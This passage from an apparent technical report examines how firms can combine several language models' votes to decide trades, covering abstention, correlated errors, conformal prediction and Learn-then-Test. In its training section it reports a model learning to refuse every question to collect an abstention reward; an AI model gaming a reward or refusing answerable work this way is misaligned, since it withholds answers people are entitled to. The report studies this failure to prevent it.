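**Stated confidence.** When a model is told to answer only if confident, giving an answer implies that it is confident. With the AA-Omniscience prompt, 44% of GPT-5's answers were right in 2025, as were about 93% of Gemini 4 Carbon's in 2026. Kalai and colleagues told models that the penalty for a wrong answer was 3, which meant they should answer only if at least 75% confident, but fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

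Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can help show when it should not answer. In the 2025 test on heart-surgery reports, answers to one question were right 93% of the time when enough copies of a model agreed, compared with 70% overall. The two-answer check on Gemini 3 Pro withheld about 29 answers per 100 questions. About two thirds of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 28% of all its answers. Agreement is less useful when a model repeats itself, as Gemini-3.5-Flash did on legal documents. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a model doesn't know the answer. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model in a Google DeepMind test got 92.4% of easy questions right every time, so it failed at least once on the others.

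**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it votes with a single word, the probability of "yes" can serve as its confidence, without extra computation. But many companies don't show users these probabilities. They can also be misleading after a long chain of reasoning, because once the model has written that a trade looks good, "yes" is almost certain to follow. Checking the probabilities while the model is still reasoning can help avoid this problem, and can also show when it has reasoned for long enough.

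### When an answer stops changing

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so an operator may want to stop it once the model has settled on an answer. One method is to interrupt the reasoning at intervals, ask for the current answer and stop when several in a row agree. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on mathematics problems. They let each model finish, then asked for its answer at many points in the saved reasoning, so the interruptions couldn't affect the result.

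In 1,500 runs of one small model, the answer was right only 50.5% of the time when three checks first agreed, compared with 90.7% when the runs finished. On one problem the model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before it reached the right one, 46.

Checking a model's answer partway through its reasoning forces it to give one even if it doesn't have one yet. Mo and colleagues worded the question in two ways at the same point in the reasoning. In the first tenth of a run, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. An early answer can therefore be a placeholder that the model repeats because nothing has replaced it yet.

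Requiring more agreement helps, but it removes most of the savings. With twelve matching checks in a row, the method still saved 32% of the tokens, but about one stop in nine recorded an answer that the model would have changed if it had continued. In 155 of these 216 stops, the model would have corrected a mistake. It would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in only 16, and one wrong answer with another in the remaining 45.

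Each of these checks uses a longer part of the same reasoning, so an early mistake can affect them all, and they shouldn't be counted as separate votes. Separate runs can at least make different mistakes. A method called DEER stops when the model gives a trial answer a high enough probability. At a saving of 28%, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the best rule based on agreement.

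### What prompts can do

Models often abstain only when the prompt says they may. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 100 questions where abstaining was always correct. None of them abstained without an instruction. With an instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62.

Prompts have large effects on newer models too. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested how models controlling robots respond to instructions they should not carry out, such as contradictory or physically impossible ones. A warning in the prompt raised the average abstention rate from 12% to 82% for GPT 5.4 Mini and from 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6.

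Such tests can't show that abstention has become more informative, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score. A fair test also needs questions that the model should answer. Kirichenko and colleagues included some, and found that a prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, with few additional needless abstentions. But they doubt that the prompt improves the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

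The same wording also affects models differently. All eight models in the Arctic test received the same prompt, but their abstention rates on the original questions ranged from zero to 63%. Stating a penalty for wrong answers helps, as Kalai and colleagues found, but doesn't stop models from answering too often. A firm should test its prompt on each model separately, using past trades, including good ones.

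### Training models to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention during training. For example, a right answer might earn 1, a wrong one 0 and "don't know" 0.3. The model then does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

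If the reward for abstaining is too generous, a model may learn to abstain on everything. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Early in training, when a model still gets most questions wrong, answering "don't know" is the easiest way to earn a reward. In one setting, the model was quickly abstaining on 100% of questions. KARL avoids this by tying the reward to an estimate of what the model knows.

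Testing whether a model knows when to abstain requires deciding which questions it knows. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) compares the trained model with its original version. The trained model should still answer the questions the original got right and abstain on those it got wrong. This test is practical, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained small reasoning models to stop soon after they notice that information is missing. Their reward is

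$$r=0.5+0.5a-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where a is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 if it doesn't, n is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and k is the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns 0.917.

This training improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a simple penalty on length. Rewarding only correct responses, including correct abstentions, also improved abstention and reduced accuracy by just 2 points, but it shortened the reasoning much less. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding the model for recognising them. The test questions came from the same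 two collections as most of the training questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks, such as judging trades.

### When a missing vote isn't doubt

A model can fail to vote for reasons other than uncertainty. Its reasoning may reach the length limit before it answers, or its answer may be in a form that the counting program can't read. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, recorded these cases separately for ten open models that answered science questions 24 times each. On average, 3.5% of runs produced no usable vote, and about 85% of those hit the length limit. The limit cut off 10.4% of runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and none by Gemma-4-31B, so counting only missing votes could make GLM look like the more cautious model.

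Missing votes can also change the result. Ali's scheme counts blanks as a separate category, which can win the vote but is never correct. On difficult computer-forensics tasks, GPT-OSS-20B gave no answer in 96.6% of cases. About a third of the answers it did give were right, but its vote over 24 runs was never correct because the blanks won. A blank in these tasks may mean that the model was unsure or that the run ended too soon, and the published rates don't distinguish the two.

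If a firm records these cases separately, as it should with timeouts, it can repeat a cut-off run with a higher limit, and it can ask a model to answer again in the right format if its first answer was unreadable. It has to do so regardless of how the other models voted, because rerunning only the votes that might produce a majority for buying would lead to more bad trades.

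## What happens when the voters make the same mistakes?

If voters tend to be wrong on the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent voters. A quorum that would produce a net gain with independent voters can then produce a net loss, and adding more voters may not help.

### The five-voter example with shared errors

Error correlation measures how closely two voters' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if both voters are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose five voters are each right 70% of the time, as before, but any two of them have an error correlation of 0.3. If one voter is wrong about a question, a second is wrong with probability 0.51 instead of 0.30.

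Errors become correlated in this way when some questions are harder than others. Let each question have its own competence p, the same for all five voters, and let p vary between questions according to a Beta distribution with mean 0.7. On any one question, the voters still err independently. For an error correlation of ρ, the two parameters of the distribution have to be 0.7k and 0.3k, with k = 1/ρ − 1. Here k is 7/3, and the probability that all five voters are wrong is

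$$\prod_{j=0}^{4}\frac{0.3k+j}{k+j}=0.300\times 0.510\times 0.623\times 0.694\times 0.742=0.049.$$

Each factor is the probability that the next voter is wrong, given that all the previous ones were. If the errors were independent, every factor would be 0.3 and the product would be 0.002.

By the same method, all five are right with probability 0.358. The panel is unanimous in 41% of cases instead of 17%, but a unanimous answer is right only 88% of the time instead of 98.6%. The table uses the earlier payoffs, in which a right bet earns 1.

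| Vote | Share of cases | Leading answer right | Same, with independent errors | Average result if a wrong bet loses 3 | Average result if a wrong bet loses 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 28% | 0.57 | 0.70 | −0.71 | −5.82 |
| 4–1 | 31% | 0.72 | 0.927 | −0.11 | −3.43 |
| 5–0 | 41% | 0.88 | 0.986 | +0.52 | −0.93 |

If a wrong bet loses 15, betting on unanimous votes now loses an average of 0.38 per case, counting the cases in which the firm does nothing, so the firm should not bet. The same rule earned 0.13 with independent voters. If a wrong bet loses 3, the firm should now require five votes instead of four, and it earns 0.21 per case instead of 0.44.

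A bigger panel helps less than it would if the voters were independent. On about 23% of questions, p is below one half, so a larger panel's majority is more likely to be wrong. However many voters the firm adds, the majority can't be right more than about 77% of the time. Twelve voters would all have to agree to justify a bet that could lose 15, whereas four would be enough if their errors were independent.

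The firm can't detect the problem from the high rate of unanimity alone, because independent voters with competence 0.84 would be unanimous about as often, and their unanimous votes would almost always be right. To detect it, the firm has to compare past votes with results.

### How similar are real models' errors?

An error correlation of 0.3 is modest compared with what researchers have measured. In the nine-judge panel that Kohli estimated to be worth about two independent votes, the average was 0.39. The estimate comes from a formula in survey statistics for the effective number of votes:

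$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

As the number of judges n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of 21 judges that checked product data for online shops. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

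Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. Nine equally accurate judges who erred independently would have been right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on unanimously. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Such weights can reduce a bad judge's influence, but they can't add information that none of the judges has.

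*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons. It covers 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models that rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. For the two question sets, the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

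| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. A firm that replaces all its voters with more accurate models may therefore see fewer errors, but the voters may be more likely to share the errors that remain.

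When models are wrong, they can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, because test writers include wrong options meant to look right. Some shared errors may be correct answers that the answer key marks wrong, and good models would be especially likely to agree on those. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong voters always agree, so a firm deciding whether to trade needs to know how often its models are wrong together.

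### Choosing models that fail differently

Picking models from different companies helps a little, but a firm could also compare how the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together, which is more when the responses share patterns. Some of that saving could come from the models using the same characters, so they repeated the measurement with the characters scrambled and kept only the part of the result that depended on character order.

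Pairs of models whose writing had less in common by this measure also gave the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks. The rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 after accounting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The excess of shared errors over chance was 0.167 in the group of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 in the group with the least similar. Similarity in meaning alone did not predict shared errors.

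This could help a firm choose a panel before it has a record of trades, but the relationship is weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. Tieman and Markou also studied only pairs and did not test whether a panel chosen this way votes better.

### The shared-error floor

Ning Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, extends the Beta calculation to questions with more than two answers. Three measurements describe the panel: the models' average accuracy a, their average error correlation ρ, and the probability s that a model which is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. For M models, the probability that all of them give the same wrong answer is

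$$\text{floor}=s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

The product is the probability that every model is wrong, and s^M is the probability that they then all choose the common wrong answer. Multiplying the two gives the shared-error floor, which is the probability of an error that remains even if the system acts only on unanimous votes.

With two possible answers, s is 1 and the formula gives the 0.049 of the five-voter example. If there were many possible answers and s were 0.5, the floor would drop to 0.0015, and a unanimous answer would be right 99.6% of the time. A firm might learn more by asking its models for a number, such as a company's earnings next quarter, than by asking whether to buy the company's shares, because models that make different mistakes would usually give different numbers.

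Liu tested the law on seven benchmarks with a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The first five benchmarks in the table are mathematics tests, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. The law's predictions are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Most common answer right | All four give the same wrong answer | Action rate if all four must agree | Right when all four agree |
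|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% (97.5%) | 1.4% (1.0%) | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% (95.9%) | 0.4% (0.6%) | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% (75.9%) | 4.0% (2.2%) | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% (75.6%) | 0% (1.1%) | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME-2025 | 43.3% (53.1%) | 0% (1.6%) | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% (38.1%) | 3.0% (3.0%) | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% (46.1%) | 14.3% (15.5%) | 48.0% | 70.2% |

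The predictions are off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for accuracy and 0.9 for the floor. They use a refined formula that allows for several common wrong answers instead of one. With a single value of s, the law would have predicted a floor of 41% on MMLU-Pro. Liu measured the inputs on the same questions as the outcomes, so the close fit mainly shows that a few numbers can summarise a panel's behaviour. Predicting future votes is harder because it requires a sample of questions with known answers (Liu suggests a few hundred) and the assumption that later questions will be similar.

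On mathematics, unanimity was a good reason to act. When the panel answered only if it was unanimous, it answered 85% of the MATH-500 problems and got 99.5% of those right. The perfect scores on AIME are less informative because they cover only ten problems from 2024 and six from 2025.

On GPQA, the models were unanimous on only 26 questions, and six of those answers didn't match the answer key. Liu found that two of the six were right but in a different format from the key. Counting those as correct, the panel was right on 22 of 26, or 85%. The other four errors came from conventions or assumptions that all the models shared. In one, every model gave a quantity of energy per mole when the key gave it per gram.

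The results on MMLU-Pro are harder to trust. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 85.0% on 200 MMLU-Pro questions. Liu's panel included the same model but scored only 45.8%. Differences in prompts or grading probably explain much of this gap, and they could also have inflated the number of shared errors.

### When every model is wrong

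Chen studies how often all the models are wrong on the same question, whether or not they give the same answer. If this happens on 5% of questions, no vote can be right more than 95% of the time, because it can only choose among the models' answers.

The average error correlation between pairs of voters does not determine how often all the voters are wrong together. Suppose three voters are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are independent, so the average correlation is zero. If the errors of all three are fully independent, the three are wrong together 12.5% of the time. If the third voter is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right, the three are never wrong together. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, the three are wrong together 25% of the time.

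Real models were wrong together more often than the pairwise correlations between their errors implied. Chen found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all got the same 5.2% of the tested MATH-500 problems wrong. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 2.1%. The difference is based on only 17 problems, but it is a reason to count a panel's joint errors directly when enough past cases are available.

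Chen also found that 12.7% of GPQA questions got no correct answer from any model when the answer options were removed. Open questions are harder because models can't pick the right answer from a list. But if the models' wrong answers differ, a group that requires agreement does nothing, which is usually better than acting on a shared mistake.

### When the best model should decide alone

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given.

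The researchers attribute this to shared errors. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal competence must have contributed too, because the models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%. Voting scored about 10 points above this average, but a majority of 15 independent voters with the same average would have been right about 98% of the time. Shared errors removed most of the benefit of voting, and the rest was not enough to make up for the weaker models.

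*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. A majority vote of twelve models was right on 88.0% of them, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, and cost 10.2 times as much. The best group of four reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost, but finding that group required knowing the answers. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best group of five models scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%, a difference of about nine questions out of 359. This group was also chosen using its results on the test questions. One of the five models had only 0.8 billion parameters, so even a weak model may be useful if its mistakes differ from those of the others.

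The earlier group with competences 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 shows how little correlation it takes to change which choice is best. With independent errors, its majority is right with probability 0.826. If the two weaker voters have an error correlation of c with each other, but their errors are still independent of the strongest voter's, the probability becomes

$$0.826-0.126c.$$

The majority's probability of being right falls below the best model's 0.8 once the correlation c exceeds about 0.21. At 0.34, the average correlation between judges from different families in *SynthAVE*, the majority is right with probability 0.783, so the firm would do better to follow its best model.

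Diversity helps most when the models are about equally good. Chen found that when members were of equal quality, a mixed group with less similar errors beat repeated answers from one model. The *SynthAVE* panel also beat every one of its judges, even though it was worth only 2.6 votes. Voting is also useful when the firm doesn't know which model is best. The comparisons above identify the best model with hindsight, but a firm with 20 completed trades may easily pick the wrong one.

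Another option is to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, as *From Small to Large* suggests. Chen's experiments suggest this is difficult. On a mix of benchmarks, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and picking a model with the right answer whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. Four methods for choosing the model captured almost none of this gain, and one made the results worse. When GPT-5-mini chose, it picked the same model every time.

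A panel whose majority is no better than its best model can still help the firm decide when to act. In the example with competences 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, let c be 0.3 and suppose the firm acts only when all three models agree. It then acts 47% of the time and is right in 93.5% of those cases. If its payoff threshold is 0.9, the best model alone could never justify a trade, but a unanimous panel can.

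### Why repeated runs can strengthen a wrong majority

Repeated runs of one model make the most similar errors. Ning Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. On AIME-2024, a vote over 32 runs of Qwen3-235B was right on 43.3% of the problems, while one answer from each of four different models reached 70.0%.

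That comparison covers only 30 problems, and the other three models may be better at them. Liu therefore also compared mixed panels with repeated runs of the same models, matched for average accuracy. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points higher on AIME-2024. Mixing models made little difference on AIME-2025 and GPQA, where the mixed panels' advantage ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

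On a question that the model usually gets wrong, extra runs increase the wrong answer's lead. If its competence on the question is 0.3, the typical result of 50 runs is 35 to 15 for the wrong answer. A firm that relied on the model's average competence of 0.7 would take this 20-vote lead to mean that the answer is almost certainly right.

Yi Liu's *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) works out what this means for a set of questions with two possible answers. More runs help on some questions and hurt on others, and accuracy changes more slowly on questions that a single run gets right about half the time. Overall accuracy can therefore change direction as the number of runs grows. In each of these examples from the paper, a single run is right 75% of the time.

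| Questions | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third at competence 0.25, the rest at 1 | 0.750 | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.678 | 0.667 |
| 30% at 0.4, 70% at 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.789 | 0.774 | 0.700 |
| 5/24 at 0.2, 5/24 at 0.6, the rest at 1 | 0.750 | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.743 | 0.792 |

A firm that tested three and five runs on the second set would see a small gain and might decide to use many more. With enough runs, the vote would do worse than a single run. Liu proves that no matter how many questions a test includes, a fixed number of runs per question can't generally determine how larger votes will perform.

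When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win even if the model gives it in fewer than half its runs, provided the wrong votes are split among different answers. This can't happen in a vote on whether to make a trade, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how reliable agreement is when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the sets of 50 answers, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of its sets and was wrong in 36% of those. Higher agreement usually meant a better chance of being right, but the larger model gave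 more consistent answers than the smaller one without being more accurate.

These models are old for late 2026, and some of the questions may have wrong answer keys. But a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, with ten runs on each of 48 questions, gave a similar result. On 88% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those questions.

Using another company's model only partly solves the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the shared questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14 (71%). They would be expected to match on 38% by chance, given how often each model chose each letter.

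Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across all the orders on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. A firm that repeats a question should vary the order of the choices, or it may count the model's bias toward a place in the list as evidence for a trade.

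## Can the error rate be guaranteed when the group does act?

A group can guarantee a limit on its error rate if it has enough past cases with known answers and new cases resemble them. The guarantee covers its decisions on average, not any particular one. Unlike the quorum formulas, the methods below don't require independent errors or known competences.

### When one rule is always right

Suppose a firm knows that a kind of trade makes money exactly when the share's discount reaches some threshold. The threshold is a whole number from 1% to 10%, but the firm doesn't know which, so there are ten possible rules, one of which is always right. If a trade at a 3% discount lost money and one at 7% made money, only the thresholds of 4, 5, 6 and 7 fit the record. Under all four of these rules, a trade makes money at a discount of 8% and doesn't at 2%, so the firm can be certain in both cases. At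 5% the rules give different answers, and the firm should withhold judgement.

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys methods that allow abstention. If one rule in a group is always right, the group can avoid all errors by answering only when all the rules that have not yet been wrong agree, because the perfect rule is always among them. If the group learns the outcome after each abstention, it can discard at least one rule each time, so a group of ten rules abstains at most nine times.

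The number of abstentions can be much larger when there are many rules. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 signals predicts a rise in price, and each rule names a different signal. Whenever a new signal appears, one rule predicts a rise and the others don't, so the group might abstain 999 times. A group that predicted no rise until its first mistake would be wrong only once.

Allowing a few mistakes therefore saves many abstentions. In a variant that Balsubramani describes, the group answers with the majority if few enough of the remaining rules dissent. With N rules and at most k mistakes, it withholds judgement at most

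$$(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$$

times. For 1,000 rules, that is 63 times with one mistake and 30 with two.

If the firm has a random sample of past trades instead, it can keep the rules that fit all of them and apply the unanimity test to new trades. With ten rules and 100 past trades, it has a 95% chance of getting a set of rules that abstains on at most 10% of new trades. Any other method that is certain never to be wrong must also abstain whenever this one does. But if there are infinitely many possible rules, the rules that fit the past trades may disagree with one another on almost every new trade, in which case the group hardly ever answers.

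AI models don't meet the main assumption, because none of them is always right. A firm that discarded every model after its first mistake would soon have none left, and unanimous models can still be wrong together, as the shared-error floor shows. One alternative is to give each rule a weight that falls exponentially with its past error rate, and to answer only when one side wins the weighted vote by a large enough margin. With enough data, the group is then wrong at most about twice as often as the best rule, which is a weak guarantee, and it abstains at most about five times as often as the best rule is wrong. If the best rule is wrong 2% of the time, the group is wrong at most about 4% of the time and abstains at most about 10% of the time.

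### What disagreement can guarantee

The votes can provide a stronger guarantee. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (Balsubramani, 2016) assumes that the group knows a minimum accuracy for each voter and can see their answers to a set of new cases. Its method then prepares for the worst set of correct answers consistent with this information.

Suppose three voters are each right on at least 60% of the new cases, so they average at least 1.8 correct votes per case. If they always agree, their majority could be wrong on up to 40% of cases. If they always split two to one, each case has two correct votes when the majority is right and one when it is wrong. The majority can then be wrong on at most 20% of cases, because any more errors would bring the average below 1.8. These limits hold for any pattern of shared errors.

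Balsubramani's method finds the best weights for the voters and answers with their weighted majority. When the weighted lead is small, it withholds some answers at random, more often as the lead shrinks. The worst-case number of wrong answers falls as the group withholds more, but each additional withheld answer helps less. The method also works with voters that abstain, if the group measures each one's accuracy on the cases it answers. Its weak point is the voters' minimum accuracy, which the group has to estimate from past cases and which must still hold for new ones.

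### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide which answers are still plausible for a new one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, apply it to groups of language models and call their method Conformal Social Choice. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages these across models. For each of n past questions, it calculates a score,

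$$s = 1-P(\text{right answer}),$$

where P is the average probability. A high score means that the group gave the right answer little chance. To keep the right answer in at least a share 1 − α of new cases, the system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Calling this score q, it keeps every answer whose average probability is at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one answer survives and escalates otherwise.

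Suppose a firm has 19 past questions and wants to keep the right answer 90% of the time. It takes the 18th score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the firm keeps every answer with an average probability of at least 0.25. Three models then judge how two shares will move.

| | Rise | Fall | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share A, three models | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
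| Share A, average | **0.70** | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share B, three models | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Share B, average | **0.60** | **0.30** | 0.10 |

For share A, only "rise" remains, so the firm buys. For share B, both "rise" and "fall" remain, so the firm escalates, even though all three models rate a rise as most likely.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new question comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than q, in which case the right answer stays in the set. This holds even if the models' probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities leave more answers in the set.

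### Wrong agreement after a debate

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the method on Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. The models answered ten-option questions from eight subjects in the MMLU-Pro benchmark over four rounds. From the second round on, each model saw a summary of the others' reasoning. The researchers used half of the questions to set the thresholds and the remaining 4,158 for the test.

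Debate raised the accuracy of the majority vote in every subject, for example from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering, but it also produced a lot of false agreement. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended up unanimously wrong on 469 of them (23.9%). Including the questions on which they were unanimously wrong from the start, the total was 586. By the last round, the models were unanimous on about 97% of all questions, and a group that acted on every unanimous answer would have been wrong on 14.6% of those.

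With a target of keeping the right answer 95% of the time, the conformal rule would have escalated 480 of the 586 questions on which the models were unanimously wrong. It would also have escalated about 1,095 of the 3,434 on which they were unanimously right, or 2.3 right answers for every wrong one. About 4% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong.

Simpler rules did about as well. They used either the average probability of the leading answer or the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers.

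| Rule | Wrong consensus escalated | Right consensus escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 95% target | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Act if the leading answer has at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Same, with a threshold tuned on past questions | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy threshold tuned on past questions | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The conformal rule sent about 15 more wrong answers and about 175 more right ones to human review than the fixed threshold of 0.95 did. A firm would prefer it only if mistakes were very costly or human review very cheap. Its advantages are that it guarantees how often its list of plausible answers includes the right one, and that it gives the reviewer this list. The list is of little use when there are only two possible answers, as in a decision on whether to buy.

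### Set coverage is not accuracy

The guarantee applies to set coverage, which is how often the set of surviving answers contains the right one. It doesn't limit the error rate when the group acts. Suppose a group faces 100 questions and acts only when a single answer survives. On 80 questions, several answers survive, including the right one. On the other 20, a single answer survives, and it is wrong on five of them. Set coverage is 95%, but the selective risk, or error rate when the group acts, is 25%.

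The results for mathematics and law show that set coverage can reveal very little about actions. In mathematics, the models were right about 94% of the time, so the system could nearly reach its 95% target with single answers. It escalated only 4 of 35 wrong consensus answers. In law, it escalated 97.5% of wrong consensus answers but also 95.9% of right ones, which is close to sending every question to a lawyer.

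A stricter target can prevent the group from acting. When Wang, Xie and colleagues raised the target to 99%, the sets of remaining answers generally grew as the debate went on. Debate made the models more confident, even on questions they got wrong, where they gave the right answer almost no probability. To include the right answer in those cases too, the system had to keep nearly every option. On law questions, it kept an average of 9.2 of the ten options, and the group never acted.

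The guarantee also applies only to a debate round that the operator chooses in advance. If the system checks after every round and acts as soon as only one answer survives, a wrong answer has several chances to be the one left. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the surviving answer was right 91.0% of the time when only one was left after the first round, but 80.7% when this first happened in the third.

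### Learn-then-Test

A method called Learn-then-Test limits the selective risk itself. The group needs a score that tends to be higher for right answers, and a list of possible thresholds for it. For each threshold, it looks at the n past cases it would have answered and counts the errors E among them. It then asks how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit α:

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le E].$$

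If this probability is small enough, the threshold passes. The group uses the passing threshold that lets it act most often, and does nothing if none passes.

The more thresholds the group tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. Suppose the group tests 40 thresholds and accepts a 5% risk of choosing one whose true error rate exceeds the limit. A threshold then passes only if the probability of seeing so few errors, were its true error rate at the limit, is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. With a limit of 15% and 100 answered cases, a threshold passes with four errors (0.0004) but fails with five (0.0016).

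Stricter limits need many more past cases, even when the group has made no mistakes at all.

| Limit on selective risk | Answered cases needed if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 15% | 42 |
| 5% | 131 |
| 1% | 666 |

A firm that makes one trade a week would need almost 13 years of its own results to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, and longer if it made any mistakes.

Some other methods limit the probability that the group both answers and is wrong, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes about earlier work. That limits errors as a share of all cases. This share can be much lower than the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered cases.

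### When all eight medical answers are wrong

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test in a system called ProbeGuard. ProbeGuard builds on a program that asks a small model, Qwen3-8B, the same medical question eight times. If the answers differ, the program searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. The vote count can't be used to find these errors because it was eight to zero on all 746 questions. Agreement that took longer to reach was less reliable, and answers that converged only in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time.

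ProbeGuard makes two further checks on the unanimous answers. It extracts the conclusion from each of the eight explanations, and another model measures how much the conclusions support one another. If the answer rests on a shared misconception, the model may invent a different justification each time. ProbeGuard also searches for evidence against the answer, shows it to the model, and counts how many of eight new answers match the original.

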